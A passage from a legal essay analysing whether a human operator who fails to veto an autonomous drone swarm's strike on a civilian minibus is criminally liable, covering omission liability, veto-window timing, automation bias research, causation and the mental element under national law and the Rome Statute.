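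France is the main exception, because its law doesn't officially recognise commission by omission. Roth thinks the difference is smaller than it looks, since France has many separate offences of failing to act and defines negligence broadly enough to cover much of the same conduct. An operator tried there might face a charge of negligent killing where a German court would consider a war crime by omission.

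### The gatekeeper who went to lunch

England has no general clause either. Its judges have decided case by case who had a duty to act, and one of those cases is unusually similar to that of the minibus.

Pittwood's job was to keep the gate at a level crossing near Glastonbury shut whenever a train was passing. According to LawTeacher's *R v Pittwood* (2018), he opened it to let a cart through and then went to lunch without closing it. A hay cart later crossed in front of a train, which killed a man named White. In *Rex v Pittwood* (1902), the court held Pittwood guilty of manslaughter through gross negligence. His duty came from his contract with the railway company, to which White was not a party, but the judge held that such a duty could support a conviction because the gate was there to protect the public.

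The operator's post also exists to keep people away from an approaching dangerous machine, which carries on if the operator does nothing. In Variant B, even the reason for doing nothing is similar, though it is a phone rather than lunch. An operator's lawyer would gain little by arguing that the passengers were strangers to whom the operator had promised nothing.

One difference is that Pittwood had opened the gate himself, and the court described his conduct as misfeasance, meaning that he did something badly rather than doing nothing. The operator who launched the swarm is in a similar position. The operator who took over the screen is more like a relief gatekeeper who starts a shift, finds the gate already open and goes to lunch without closing it. "Misfeasance" would be an odd word for that, but a court would probably convict the relief gatekeeper too, because the duty to keep the gate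 shut came with the job.

Pittwood also had far longer than ten seconds to remember the gate. Manslaughter requires only gross negligence, while the war crimes of unlawful attack generally require more. The case supports the claim that an omission at a post like the operator's can be a killing, but not that the killing is a war crime.

A later English case, *R v Dytham* (1979), points to a lesser charge. A uniformed police officer on duty did nothing while others beat a man to death outside a nightclub. The court upheld his conviction for misconduct in a public office, which punished him for neglecting his duty, not for the death.

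### The article missing from the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute has no equivalence clause, but a draft sent to the 1998 Rome conference included one in Article 28, on omissions. Roth reproduces the article, which still had several phrases in brackets because states hadn't agreed on them. It covered a person who could prevent the result of an offence but intentionally or knowingly failed to, and who either had an existing obligation "under this Statute" or had created the danger that led to the crime.

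Even this draft would have treated an operator who launched the swarm differently from one who took over monitoring it later. The first could have been covered by the wording on creating a danger. The second would have been covered only if the Statute itself obliged them to act, and it doesn't oblige anyone to veto a strike. On a literal reading, a duty under Additional Protocol I or the unit's orders would not have been enough.

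The negotiators dropped the article on omission liability, largely because the French delegation objected that such liability was unknown in French law and would infringe the principle of legality. Under that principle, which the German *Criminal Code* (1998) states in its first section, an act can be punished only if the law made it criminal beforehand. According to *Revisiting Omission Liability at the ICC in the Wake of Evolving Weapons Technology* (Gurpur and Banyal, 2021), Per Saland, who chaired the working group on general principles, explained that the deletion left room for the court to develop the idea through its own case law.

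Scholars disagree about what the deletion implies. Roth thinks it was a missed opportunity, not a prohibition. He points out that the Statute requires criminal "conduct", which can include doing nothing. He adds that its strict construction rule applies to the definitions of crimes, but arguably not to the general rules on how people become responsible for them. Gurpur and Banyal also think the court can punish omissions, and mention an operator who doesn't call off a robot about to shoot indiscriminately.

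On the other side, the Australian scholar Gideon Boas regards command responsibility as the only true form of omission liability in international criminal law. Kai Ambos, a German authority, reads the Statute as containing no general rule on omissions, though he accepts that one exists as a general principle of law. According to Bo, Knut Dörmann, who wrote a standard work on the Elements of Crimes, takes the narrower view that failing to suspend an unlawful attack is a war crime under the Statute only so far as the failure is evidence of an intent to attack civilians. On that view, the operator in Variant A, who knew what the target was, could be liable, but the one with the phone almost certainly would not be.

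The judges have hinted at the more permissive view. In early decisions in the Lubanga and Katanga cases, both about crimes in the Congo, they read "conduct" as covering omissions as well as acts. Srovin Coralli calls this "quite revolutionary" given the drafting history. But she wrote in 2022 that, to her knowledge, no international criminal tribunal had ever convicted anyone for an omission alone. She suggests that prosecutors prefer cases involving visible acts because intent is easier to prove from acts and many people think omissions are less blameworthy.

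If the Statute doesn't settle the question, the judges may turn to customary law or to general principles from national legal systems. Gurpur and Banyal think custom is the weaker basis, because the clearest examples are old British and American military trials and Article 86(1) requires punishment only for grave breaches. They prefer general principles, since countries as different as Germany, Japan, China and the United States punish omissions where there was a legal duty to act. But they worry that judges would look only at the laws they could easily obtain. In its Erdemović case, the Yugoslavia tribunal surveyed the duress laws of about twenty countries.

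Roth goes further and thinks the practice may already be dense enough to count as customary law, though he acknowledges that most scholars disagree. A conviction of the Variant A operator at the ICC therefore looks possible but would probably take a long appeal.

### Crimes of conduct and crimes of result

The definition of the crime creates another obstacle at the ICC. Under AP I, the crime of attacking civilians requires death or serious injury, so lawyers call it a crime of result. The Rome Statute makes it a crime of conduct, so directing the attack is enough even if every shot misses.

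Bo notes that commission by omission seems to apply only to crimes of result. Section 13 of the German code refers to failing to prevent "a result", and the passengers' deaths are a result the operator could have prevented. It is much harder to say how an operator directs an attack by not pressing a button.

Roth rejects the restriction to crimes of result and holds that people can also commit crimes of conduct by omission. The drafters of the Elements of Crimes discussed adding death or injury to the ICC's version and decided against it, so prosecutors don't have to prove which attack killed whom. If omissions counted only for crimes of result, this definition would make ordinary attacks easier to prosecute but, strangely, let the silent operator escape, even though the passengers died. A prosecutor could answer that a strike is an event like any other, and that an operator with a duty to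 veto can fail to prevent it. This seems reasonable, but the judges would have to extend the wording of a crime that they must construe strictly.

### Helping a crime by doing nothing

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried crimes from the wars of the 1990s, accepted that someone can commit a crime by omission, but most of its omission cases concerned people who had assisted crimes by others. In 2009 its appeal judges upheld liability for assisting by omission in the case of Veselin Šljivančanin, a Yugoslav army officer who had failed to protect prisoners of war near Vukovar. A later review changed part of the outcome but not this point of law.

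According to Roth, the tribunal required that the accused had a personal and specific duty to protect the victims, and that the failure to act had a substantial effect on the crime. The prosecution didn't have to prove that the crime would not have happened if the accused had acted. That would be a lighter burden than the one for committing the crime oneself, so a prosecutor may be tempted to charge the operator with assisting.

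An operator can only assist a crime that someone else commits. A drone can't commit one, and in the minibus case the launch commander wanted to hit military vehicles. If nobody else had a guilty mind, the operator in Variant A did not help a criminal. A charge of assisting a crime makes more sense if the commander was standing behind the operator, also recognised the minibus and wanted it destroyed.

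Some of these cases concerned an "approving spectator", whose mere presence encouraged the people committing the crime. Spectators are liable only if they have enough standing for their presence to legitimise what is happening, and Roth adds that they must also have a legal duty to act. The idea applies poorly to a swarm, because an onlooker's presence doesn't encourage software.

### Where a duty to veto could come from

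Omission liability always requires a legal duty to act, and the power to stop the harm doesn't create that duty alone. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Erhard Milch, a German air force field marshal, over medical experiments on prisoners. Roth explains that Milch's duties concerned building and delivering aircraft, so the judges found he had no specific duty to stop the experiments, even if he had the power. Roth thinks a court today would probably find this reasoning too formal. The case still helps an operator whose only task was, for example, to veto strikes on friendly troops.

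German lawyers call a person with such a duty a guarantor. The duty may be to look after particular people or to control a source of danger. There are three plausible grounds for saying the operator has such a duty.

| Ground of the duty | Operator who launched the swarm | Operator who inherited the screen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post and orders | Yes, if the post includes checking targets | Yes, on the same condition | The orders may be missing or narrow |
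| Control of a dangerous thing | Yes | Yes, from the handover onwards | Depends on how much control there really is |
| Having created the danger | Yes | Usually not | A court may treat the launch itself as the crime |

The most natural ground for a duty to act, for the operator who took over the screen, is the post itself, as it was for Pittwood. In a military example, the Essen Lynching Case of 1945, a British court convicted a German private who was escorting captured airmen and stood by while a crowd killed them. He had no command over the crowd, but the prisoners were in his charge.

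Lawyers disagree about whether national orders can support an international crime. Roth reports the objection that a soldier could then be a war criminal in one army and innocent in another because their manuals differ. But international law doesn't specify who does what inside a unit, so a court can hardly avoid looking at national rules. Basing the duty on IHL alone is also contested, because it is disputed whether IHL binds individuals, and many scholars think its provisions are too loosely worded for a criminal conviction. Some of the Yugoslavia tribunal's decisions required the duty to come from criminal law, which would exclude both orders and Article 57. Roth thinks this makes no sense, because if a criminal law expressly required the act, failing to do it would already be a separate offence. The safest course for a prosecutor is to use IHL to establish the general duty to spare civilians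 and the orders to show that it fell to this operator.

Control of a dangerous thing depends less on orders. Bo, following the scholar Michael Duttwiler, includes people who supervise dangerous objects, and she counts autonomous weapons as objects. This would cover an operator who really controlled the swarm, even if the unit had never written down what the veto was for. Someone who can stop single strikes but can't recall the drones controls less of the danger than the launch commander.

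The best ground for holding an operator who launched the swarm liable for staying silent is that the operator created the danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his arson conviction because he had started the fire and did nothing when he noticed it. An operator who lawfully launches a swarm and later sees it close in on a minibus is in a similar position. Roth warns that this kind of omission matters only if the court doesn't find that the earlier act caused the harm. If it does, it would punish the act instead. The ground is therefore most useful when Gaeta's argument fails, for example because the judges refuse to treat launch and strike as one continuing act.

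### Silence as approval

All of this assumes that the operator did nothing. But one could argue that in a system that strikes by default, letting the countdown run out is a way of approving the strike. NATO takes some decisions by a "silence procedure", under which a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline, so a delegate who reads the proposal, likes it and keeps quiet has agreed to it.

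The operator in Variant A is much like that delegate. If the unit had configured the same swarm to wait for approval, this operator would presumably have pressed the button, and it seems arbitrary for guilt to depend on a console setting. Control Council Law No. 10, under which the Allies tried suspects in occupied Germany, offers some precedent because it covered people who took "a consenting part" in a crime. Roth cites an Allied draft directive from 1944 that applied this to a superior officer who knew of a planned war crime, could have prevented it and did nothing. The Rome Statute has no such phrase, but if Gaeta is right that "directing" an attack includes every step in deciding on it, knowing assent from the person with the final say could be one of those steps. A prosecutor could then charge the operator who took over the screen without basing the case on an omission.

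It would be a mistake to treat silence as approval in every unvetoed engagement. Silence expresses approval only if the person knows what the question is and is free to answer no. In Variant B, the operator with the phone never learned that there was a question. In Variant D, the operator may have said no, and the swarm struck anyway. If a court treated the expired countdown as approval in those cases, the engineers who chose the default would in effect have decided in advance that the operator approved, and the prosecutor could skip the proof of duty and capacity that omission liability requires.

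Whether silence meant yes therefore depends on how the particular unit worked. If its crews normally studied each image and let engagements of good targets proceed, the operator's silence in Variant A is fairly strong evidence of a decision. If half the announcements expired because nobody had time to open them, silence is very weak evidence, and the prosecutor would need something else, such as a remark to a colleague or a recording of where the operator was looking.

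## Whether the operator had a real chance to veto

The law doesn't punish people for failing to do the impossible, even if the operator had a duty to veto and a court is willing to treat silence as an act. This defence arises in Variant C, where twelve announcements arrive together, and in Variant D, where the radio link is too slow for any veto. The operator in Variant B, who was looking at a phone, may also claim that ten seconds were never enough. An investigator therefore has to work out what the operator could have done in the particular strike, and by when.

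### Reconstructing the window

The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) argues that a person needs a communications link, time to decide and attention to spare to control individual strikes, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, separates the overseer's capability (permissions, skills and a correct picture of the situation) from whether the intervention itself is feasible. A rested, well-trained operator may still be unable to veto a strike because the veto button doesn't work.

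| Record | What it can establish | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Screen recording | What the operator could see, from when and for how long | An announcement may have reached the console but sat below the visible part of a list |
| Announcement queue | What else was pending in the same seconds | Some pending targets may already have had a review |
| Control settings and fault reports | Whether the veto and any abort-all worked, and whether this operator had permission to use them | A control may have worked in the pre-flight test and failed later |
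| Link log | How long the announcement took to arrive and a veto took to travel back | The two directions may differ |
| Drone log | The last moment at which the drone could break off | That moment may come before the countdown ends |
| Camera, audio and phone records | Where the operator's attention was | Many units won't have them |
| Roster and earlier reports | Hours on watch, and any warnings about overload | Complaints made aloud leave no trace |

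The console's countdown needs to be checked carefully against the drone's, because it may lag behind. Suppose a drone announces that it will strike in ten seconds, but the announcement takes six seconds to reach the console, which then starts its own ten-second countdown. The operator sees ten seconds left when the drone has four. If the operator vetoes with three seconds showing, the console log records the veto as in time, although the drone struck three seconds earlier.

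A delay of six seconds in each direction also produces Variant D. An operator who pressed the button as soon as the announcement appeared would send the veto at second 6, and it would arrive at second 12. An abort-all would be no faster over the same link, so the operator could not have saved the passengers by anything done after the announcement appeared.

Shorter delays matter too, because the operator's usable time is the window minus the delay in each direction. If each delay is one second, eight seconds remain, which is exactly enough for one proper review but leaves no time to notice the message or press the button. With longer delays, the operator can't fully review even a single announcement, so the operator with the phone has a better defence than first appears.

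Having only eight seconds to veto is still not a complete defence, because an operator may recognise an obvious minibus in much less time. An investigator could test this by showing the same image on the same console to several trained operators, without telling them what is wrong with it, and timing how long they take to veto.

### Twelve reviews in ten seconds

In Variant C, the operator has ten seconds, but reviewing all twelve targets at eight seconds each would take 96. Even with no delay on the link, they can finish only one review. If nothing makes the minibus stand out, they have to pick a target at random and have a one in twelve chance (about 8%) of reviewing the minibus.

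Far fewer than twelve announcements can overload the operator. If two arrive at the same moment, the operator can review only one in time. To review both, the operator needs them to arrive at least six seconds apart. Over a longer period, the operator can keep up with about one announcement every eight seconds.

The total number of targets is a poor guide to whether an operator had a real chance to veto. The Cipher Brief asks when human validation becomes a fiction, and gives the example of Ukraine's Avengers software, which can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. At eight seconds each, reviewing them all would take about 27 hours. One person could do that in a working week if the targets arrived evenly, but in a battle they won't.

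An investigator can learn little from the number of drones about whether the operator had a real chance to veto. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found that one experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones, but could manage the missions and payloads of no more than three. Three drones that each find a possible target in the same second may overwhelm an operator who could easily supervise thirty that find nothing for an hour.

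A prosecutor could reply that the operator should have glanced at all twelve images instead of studying one. That allows about 0.8 seconds per image, including the time to move between them. The operator might spot the minibus that way if the images are large and the minibus is obvious. But *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a fighter pilot who gets a rapid list of targets from a drone might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat.

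A sudden rush of announcements may also be harder to handle than a steady load. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Changes of two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight or more. Participants described the big jumps as stressful or panicky. They were tracking drones rather than judging targets, so the result only suggests what happens when an operator's screen goes from empty to twelve announcements.

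### Deference and long watches

In Variant B, the records may show that the operator had enough time to veto. The defence may then argue that the operator still had no real chance to do so, because people defer to machines and stop paying attention on long watches.

People can defer heavily to machine advice in the laboratory. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played a simulated drone mission. They saw a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian, then had to recall how one had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They could take as long as they liked to answer, so a short decision window doesn't explain the result.

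Trained people seem to do better. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young members of the public who had attended university. Each had seven or ten seconds to decide from wing and tail shapes whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and then received advice. When an AI adviser contradicted their first answer on the easier tasks, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of trials.

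That makes it harder for an operator's lawyer to rely on findings about the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Nine of the studies it covers found excessive deference and four did not. The evidence of deference was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks from their own work, and many of the other studies used paid online participants who had little reason to be careful.

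However, Kahn and colleagues measured only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they failed to act. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment closer to the operator's position. Forty-one people supervised four simulated surveillance drones that classified about 92% of targets correctly. In the "consent" condition, participants had to confirm each classification. In the "veto" condition, the software filed each classification and participants could correct it afterwards. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 89.1% and 88.5%, but participants left the most misclassified targets uncorrected in the veto condition. The task involved no shooting and no countdown, so the numbers don't carry over to a swarm. Still, the comparison suggests that people catch fewer of a machine's errors when they don't have to respond to each case.

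Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, cites psychological findings that people tend to trust a machine more when they have less to do themselves, when it has been reliable for a long time, and when they are watching several machines at once. A swarm operator is likely to be in all three situations, and combat stress may add to the effect.

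Time on watch also matters. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline of performance with time on task one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* reports that detection fell markedly within the first 30 minutes in Norman Mackworth's classic radar-watching experiments. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people do a driving task and a target-detection task at the same time, and found declines sooner, within about 12 minutes, though not on every measure.

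*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes two possible causes of a decline in vigilance. The watcher may get worse at telling targets from everything else, or may start to demand more evidence before reporting one. The second would be dangerous in a veto system, because a tired operator could notice that a vehicle looks odd but not think it odd enough to veto the strike.

The experiments give averages, and in all of them some people caught the error, so the evidence doesn't prove that a particular operator had no chance. It is more useful for judging how much care a court can fairly expect from an operator after forty minutes of an empty screen, and whether the officer who planned so long a watch was at fault. It offers little defense to an operator who was looking at a phone instead of the screen.

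### What the law means by being able to act

American law has the simplest test. Under section 2.01(1) of the *Model Penal Code*, an omission can make a person guilty only if they were "physically capable" of the act. Some states have enacted the rule, including Illinois, where *720 ILCS 5/4-1* refers to a duty that the offender "is physically capable of performing". *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), an American textbook, describes the Code's approach to omissions as not significantly different from the common law.

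This test clears the operator in Variant D, whose veto could not arrive in time. Variant C is harder because the operator was physically capable of pressing the veto button next to the minibus, which takes about a second, but did not know which button to press. Similarly, a stranger is physically capable of turning a safe's dial to the right numbers, but we wouldn't say that they can open the safe. A court that takes "physically" literally would find the operator capable and consider their ignorance under the mental element. The operator would probably escape a war crimes conviction either way, but a finding of incapacity ends the case earlier and also rules out lesser charges based on carelessness during the window.

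Under German law, a person is liable for an omission only if they could have done the act and could reasonably have been expected to do it. For Ambos (2019), in *Omisiones*, the central question of omission liability is whether and when we can expect someone to act, rather than whether a body moved. German lawyers also recognise a "collision of duties", in which a person has several duties to act and can carry out only one. If the duties are of equal weight, carrying out any one of them is enough. The doctrine fits Variant C well. If the operator had no way to stop all twelve targets, then by properly reviewing one they did all that was legally required, even though it was the wrong one.

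The international tribunals also require the ability to act. Bo reports this condition in the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law and in most national systems. A person can have this ability without formal power. In the Šljivančanin case, the appeal judges held that the officer should have tried to keep the military police guarding the prisoners, although he no longer had formal authority over them and his superior had ordered them to withdraw. An operator whose veto fails may therefore have to try something else, such as calling another controller, if there is time, which there usually won't be in ten seconds.

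International humanitarian law requires "feasible" precautions. A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons includes "humanitarian and military considerations" among the circumstances that determine what is feasible. Feasibility therefore depends partly on a precaution's disadvantages, not only on whether someone could physically take it.

Bo also quotes Marco Sassòli and the legal scholar Anne Quintin, who put less weight on who has authority on paper than on who has "the practical possibility to take precautions" and "the necessary knowledge of risks". This is probably the best test for a veto holder because it treats knowledge as part of the ability to veto. An operator with a perfect link and eleven other images to check has the authority to save the minibus but hardly any practical possibility of doing so by reviewing targets.

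### Does an overloaded operator have to abort everything?

An operator who can't review twelve targets in ten seconds may still be able to stop all twelve strikes by pressing an abort-all button. If there isn't one, the operator could veto targets one after another without reviewing them. At one second per veto, with no link delay, that would stop ten of the twelve strikes and give the minibus passengers about an 83% chance of surviving, compared with 8% if the operator reviewed targets properly.

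The operator in Variant C can often prevent the strike. If there is an abort-all option, the collision of duties also disappears, because a single act would satisfy all twelve duties. The hardest question about capacity is whether the law requires that act.

The argument for requiring the operator to veto unchecked targets starts from the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. An operator facing twelve unchecked targets has some doubt about each, depending on how reliable the software is. If it is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of the twelve is wrong. At 92%, the reliability of the drones in the experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, the chance is about 63%. Not every error would endanger civilians, but an operator who knows these figures can't honestly say that nothing suggested a problem.

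Aborting may also have little downside. AP I requires attackers to cancel *or suspend* an unlawful attack. If the drones can circle and send their targets again one at a time, an abort-all is only a pause. Twelve reviews would take a little over a minute and a half, which seems a minor delay when the targets are parked trucks.

However, the operator may be under orders to use the abort-all only to stop strikes on friendly troops or a swarm that is out of control. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, orders excuse a war crime only if the person was legally obliged to obey and didn't know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to ignore a recognised minibus would be manifestly unlawful, but an order not to shut down the swarm merely because the queue is long is much less clearly so.

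The operator's own troops may also depend on the strikes. If the twelve targets include vehicles firing on a friendly platoon, soldiers may die if the operator stops all the strikes. The Cipher Brief's argument that waiting for approval can get people killed in a mass drone attack applies even more strongly here, because an abort-all stops the good strikes along with the bad one. Military considerations are part of feasibility, so a lawyer can argue that aborting wasn't a feasible precaution even though the button worked.

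A general duty to abort could also defeat the mission. An operator who had to abort whenever the swarm sent more announcements than they could review would stop it each time it found several targets at once, although commanders send thirty drones in order to do that. An enemy could exploit the rule by placing a dozen cheap decoys together. The Lieber Institute similarly argues that when drones cross different kinds of terrain, setting them for the most cautious case throughout gives up most of the benefit of autonomy. But a commander can avoid much of this problem by having the swarm send its announcements one at a time, so it is partly the result of a choice the operator didn't make.

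What an overloaded operator should do depends largely on why the unit had a human check. If the state's lawyers approved the swarm on the understanding that an operator would review every target, a strike without that review falls outside what they approved. Nobody has verified the target to the required standard, so the operator should stop the strike. If the lawyers judged the software good enough to verify targets without help, the veto is an extra safeguard, and an overloaded operator who lets the strikes pass is using the system as intended. Operators may never have seen the legal review, so their training and orders have to make clear whether every target needs their review.

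IHL probably requires an abort-all when the operator knows that targets are going unchecked, the system relies on that check, and a pause would do little harm. It probably doesn't when the strikes are protecting troops under fire. In cases between these, a criminal court should hesitate to convict the operator, because the launch commander could have decided in advance how to weigh twelve strikes against one another instead of leaving the operator ten seconds to do it. Prosecution would be much easier if the operator had been clearly instructed to abort when the queue exceeded one target.

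### Fault before the window opened

An operator who could do nothing during a ten-second veto window may have been able to act an hour earlier. Courts already consider such earlier choices when they judge drivers. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court upheld an indictment against a man who had a seizure at the wheel and killed four children, because he had chosen to drive knowing that he was prone to seizures.

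An operator who takes the post drunk, or after two nights without sleep, is in a similar position if they knew the risk and could have said so. Tiredness that develops during the watch is harder to hold against them, because someone who doesn't know they have become unfit can't report it. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review of research on controllers, notes that performance can degrade without the controller or the supervisor noticing.

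Failing to report overload is a separate issue. Suppose that on three earlier missions the announcements came in bunches and half expired unread, or that in Variant D the link had been slow for twenty minutes before the swarm found the minibus, and the operator told nobody. Reporting either problem would have been easy, and in Variant D an abort-all sent during those twenty minutes would have reached the drones in time. A soldier can reasonably be expected to report such problems, even where refusing the post would mean punishment.

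But a prosecutor would have to show that speaking up would have changed the outcome. If the launch commander already knew about the bunching and flew anyway, another complaint probably wouldn't have saved the passengers. If the operator complained and received an order to carry on, the earlier fault lies mostly with whoever gave the order.

A war crime charge based on earlier fault also has to show a guilty mind. An operator who sat down tired or kept quiet about the queue had no particular minibus in mind at the time and probably no wish to hit civilians. German lawyers recognize fault in taking on a task that one can't perform, but they apply the idea mainly to negligence. Earlier fault is therefore more likely to support a charge of negligence or neglect of duty than a war crime. The exception would be an operator who deliberately made themselves unable to veto, for example by disconnecting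 the console, because they wanted the swarm to hit whatever it found.

### Would a veto have saved the passengers?

Capacity and causation are overlapping questions, but they can have different answers. If the twelve announcements of Variant C arrive while the operator is looking at a phone, and there is no abort-all, the operator has plainly neglected the post. But a careful operator who reviewed targets in random order would have missed the minibus eleven times out of twelve, so the prosecutor can't show that the neglect caused any deaths. The prosecutor could show this only if the operator had a duty to veto targets without reviewing them.

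Legal systems differ in how certain the court must be. German lawyers discuss the problem as "quasi-causation", the subject of Bock's *Die „Quasi-Kausalität“ des Unterlassens in der strafrechtlichen Fallbearbeitung*. German courts generally ask whether the omitted act would have prevented the result with a probability bordering on certainty. Some scholars would require only that the act would have reduced the risk, which is true even if it had a one-in-twelve chance of preventing the result.

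English courts are about as strict as German ones. In *R v Broughton* (2020), a man failed to get help for his girlfriend, who had taken drugs at a music festival and died. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90%. The Court of Appeal quashed his manslaughter conviction because the 10% chance that she would have died anyway left reasonable doubt. If the link log shows that one veto in ten failed to get through that day, an English court might therefore acquit the operator in Variant B of killing the passengers, even if a veto would very probably have saved them.

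Unlike the court in *Broughton*, investigators of a swarm strike may be able to replay the mission in a simulator with the recorded data, insert a veto at second 6, and see what the software does. The replay is only as reliable as its model of the link and the other drones, but it would be better evidence than a guess.

A replay could also show what happens if the swarm passes a rejected target to another drone. In some designs, a veto removes the object from the whole swarm's target list, so the causal link is straightforward. In others, the veto applies to only one drone, and another may announce the same minibus twenty seconds later. The defence could then argue that the passengers would have died anyway.

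That argument relies on the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the person's conduct. *The result and its causal explanation in Criminal Law* argues that this test sometimes leads to unacceptable results. If two people independently give someone a fatal dose of poison, each can say that the victim would have died without their dose, but courts don't usually let both go free.

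A new announcement opens a new veto window, in which the operator would have had the same duty again. A court has no reason to assume that the operator would have neglected it a second time, so it should ask what would have happened if they had vetoed every time the minibus appeared.

This answer fails if the next drone can strike without a new announcement. The operator could then have vetoed at second 6 and still seen another drone hit the minibus at second 15. Unless the operator could abort all the drones at once, they had no more of a real chance to save the passengers than the operator in Variant D.

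## What the operator knew, and which offence fits

An operator may have had a duty to veto the strike on the minibus, and enough time to do it, and still not be guilty of a war crime. Depending on what the operator knew, the same ten seconds of silence can be a war crime, manslaughter, a disciplinary offence or no offence at all. Lawyers usually distinguish four guilty states of mind, from the worst down:

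- Purpose: the operator wants the passengers dead and lets the countdown run out for that reason.
- Practical certainty: the operator has nothing against the passengers, but recognises a civilian minibus and knows that the drone will hit it.
- Recklessness: the operator realises that the vehicle may well be civilian and lets the strike pass without a good reason.
- Negligence: the operator never thinks of the danger, though a careful operator would have.

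Variant A involves purpose or practical certainty. Variant B is harder to classify because it depends on what the operator with the phone was thinking. An operator who forgot the screen was negligent, while one who thought that the software sometimes makes mistakes but kept reading messages was reckless. An investigator would want to know whether training had covered the software's error rate and whether the swarm had already made a mistake on that mission.

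Lawyers in Germany and other civil-law countries use a category close to recklessness called dolus eventualis, which means foreseeing a harm as possible and accepting it. An operator who sees the risk but sincerely trusts that no harm will result may be reckless without having accepted the harm.

Recklessness requires that the operator knew of the risk and that taking it was unjustified. In Variant C, the overloaded operator who knows the error rate is well aware that one of the twelve targets may be civilian, whereas the operator with the phone may never have thought about it, so a test of awareness alone would make the more conscientious operator look worse. The overloaded operator has a defence, however, because someone who reviews targets as fast as possible, with no abort-all, isn't taking a risk they could avoid. This defence is much weaker if there was an abort-all and the targets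 were parked trucks.

### Where recklessness is enough

Under Article 85(3) of AP I, making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach only if someone does it "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary on the treaty applies that word to a person who isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen, and excludes ordinary negligence.

The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) adopted this explanation in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Anyone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, according to the summary in the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003). The tribunal's appeal judges later took the same view, in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network.

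The Galić judgment is less clear on how much the attacker must know about the victims. The ICTY judges wrote that the accused must have been aware, "or should have been aware", that the victims were civilians. "Should have been aware" normally describes negligence, which the judges had just excluded, and the official summary mentions only awareness. A prosecutor could cite the phrase against the operator in Variant B, but it would be a weak basis for a conviction.

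The judges also distinguished doubt on the battlefield, where the presumption of civilian status applies, from doubt in court, where the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the target was a combatant. If the minibus was a grey smudge on the screen, an operator who had doubts and let the strike pass may have broken IHL and still deserve an acquittal.

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) quotes a more specific remark from the ICRC's commentary about people who don't look at all. According to the commentary, failing to take precautions, and in particular failing to seek precise information, is culpable negligence, punishable "at least by disciplinary sanctions". That describes Variant B quite well and points towards a lesser charge than a war crime.

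AP I doesn't set up a court, so this reading of "wilfully" matters mostly where national law punishes the treaty's grave breaches, as Britain's Geneva Conventions Act 1957 does.

### The stricter test at the International Criminal Court

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

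The ICC's judges first read this broadly. *ICC Statute Article 30(2)(b)* (Porro, 2017) describes a 2007 decision in the Lubanga case that accepted dolus eventualis. If the risk was substantial, judges could infer from the decision to go ahead that the person had accepted the harm. If the risk was low, the person had to have accepted the harm clearly or expressly. That reading might have covered a reckless operator in Variant B, but the judges in the Bemba case rejected it in 2009. In December 2014, the appeal judges in Lubanga confirmed that the standard is "virtual certainty".

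The ICC explained what that means in its 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader tried over an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges held that a person must find it almost impossible to imagine that the consequence won't follow. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, takes this to exclude both recklessness and dolus eventualis. But according to Badar, Ambos argued after the Bemba decision that Article 30 may still include versions of dolus eventualis that require awareness or certainty of the consequence. Such versions would be little help to a prosecutor who can prove only that the operator took a risk.

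So an operator probably commits no crime under the Rome Statute by letting the strike pass while thinking there is an even chance that the vehicle is a civilian minibus.

For the crime of attacking civilians, the Katanga test is even stricter. The judges treated the target of the attack as part of the conduct, not as a consequence of it, so the prosecutor has to prove that the accused intended civilians to be the target and knew that they were civilians. Under that test, an attacker who bombs a barracks, certain that a passing cyclist will die, isn't guilty of this crime. The operator in Variant A shouldn't succeed in arguing that they, too, only tolerated the deaths, because the strike had no target except the minibus.

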